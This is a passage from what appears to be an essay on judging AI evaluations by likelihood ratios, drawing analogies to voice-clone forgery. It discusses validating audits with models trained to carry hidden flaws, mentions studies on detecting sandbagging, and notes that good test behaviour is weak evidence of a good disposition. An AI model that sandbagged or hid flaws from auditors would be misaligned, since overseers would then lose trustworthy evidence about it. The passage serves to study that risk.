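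The same asymmetry appeared with detectors of synthetic speech, where a flag was stronger evidence than a pass. Training makes good behaviour in tests common among models of every disposition, so such behaviour is weak evidence of a good disposition. Nothing in training rewards a well-disposed model for attacking people, so an attack is still evidence of a bad one. It is not conclusive, because the model may have had good reason to believe that the situation was artificial, and an examiner should check for this.

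### Flawed models as validation samples

A speaker comparison system can't be trusted against voice clones until someone has tested it on them. Researchers can test an AI evaluation in a similar way, using a model they have deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. Because they know the model lacks the desired property, they can measure how often the evaluation passes it. Anthropic used such a model in a 2025 auditing study. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that assessed ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

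Models known to be flawed supply the missing part of the likelihood ratio, which is how often an audit flags or passes a flawed model. Suppose a laboratory audits 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones, and the audit flags 16 of the flawed models and two of the sound ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 8 (16 to 2) in favour of a flaw, and a pass has a ratio of 4.5 (18 to 4) in favour of a sound model. Without the flawed models, the laboratory would know only that the audit usually passes models that nobody suspects.

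The flawed models should first pass the ordinary evaluations that the audit is meant to supplement. Otherwise they are like voice clones that sound nothing like the speaker, and the audit adds nothing by catching them because the ordinary evaluations already do. The number of kinds of flaw also matters more than the number of flawed models, just as the number of cloning programs matters more than the number of clips.

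Adding a flaw to a model requires additional training, so an audit might detect the recent training rather than the flaw, just as one classifier of manipulated recordings relied on the silence at the start. In their work on identity, Gao and colleagues gave a model a small amount of additional training on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the examples, their test could distinguish the model from the original more than half the time, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. The laboratory can guard against this problem by giving the models without the flaw a similar amount of harmless training.

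Implanted flaws may not resemble those that arise by accident. A flaw that researchers add at the end of training may be shallower and easier to find than one that developed gradually, which would make the detection rate too high. The rate could also be too low if the researchers worked hard to hide the flaw and ordinary training doesn't hide anything. Similarly, Malinka and colleagues' clones may differ from those made with the software a real forger would choose. A known forgery still gives an evaluator some evidence about LR*F*, and an evaluation that misses even the implanted flaws has failed a fairly easy test.

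### Whether a forger needs intent

One could object that the comparison with forgery is unfair to AI models. Darien wanted people to believe that Eiswert had made the remarks. As far as anyone can tell, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers doesn't want anyone to believe anything, and its developers may honestly be trying to build a useful system. Calling the model a forger seems to assume the bad motive that an evaluation is supposed to investigate.

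The likelihood ratio depends on *p*(*e* | *F*), the probability of the observed resemblance if the producer lacks the property but something has shaped it to resemble the references. The ratio contains no term for motive, so it applies whether or not the shaping was deliberate. Harmless hoverflies evolved to look like wasps, without any intent to deceive, because birds were more likely to eat the ones that didn't look like wasps. Their stripes are therefore poor evidence of a sting. Similarly, the imitation models of 2023 were trained to produce the tokens that ChatGPT would produce, and as a result their style no longer distinguished a knowledgeable model from an ignorant one.

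The developer's choices can shape a model in the same way. A company that trains 100 versions and releases the one with the best score has selected for that score as effectively as a forger who keeps the best of 100 clones, even if everyone involved believes the score measures ability.

The objection is right about two things, though. Evidence that a model has been shaped to score well is not evidence of dishonesty, and an evaluator who finds that a score has lost its value shouldn't accuse anybody. Intent also affects how a producer responds to a new test. A person who means to deceive will study the test and adapt to it, but a training process adapts only to what goes into its score. A test that has played no part in training, and that differs enough from those that have, can therefore still separate models that have the property from those that don't. It starts to lose this advantage when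 developers use its results to decide which version of a model to keep.
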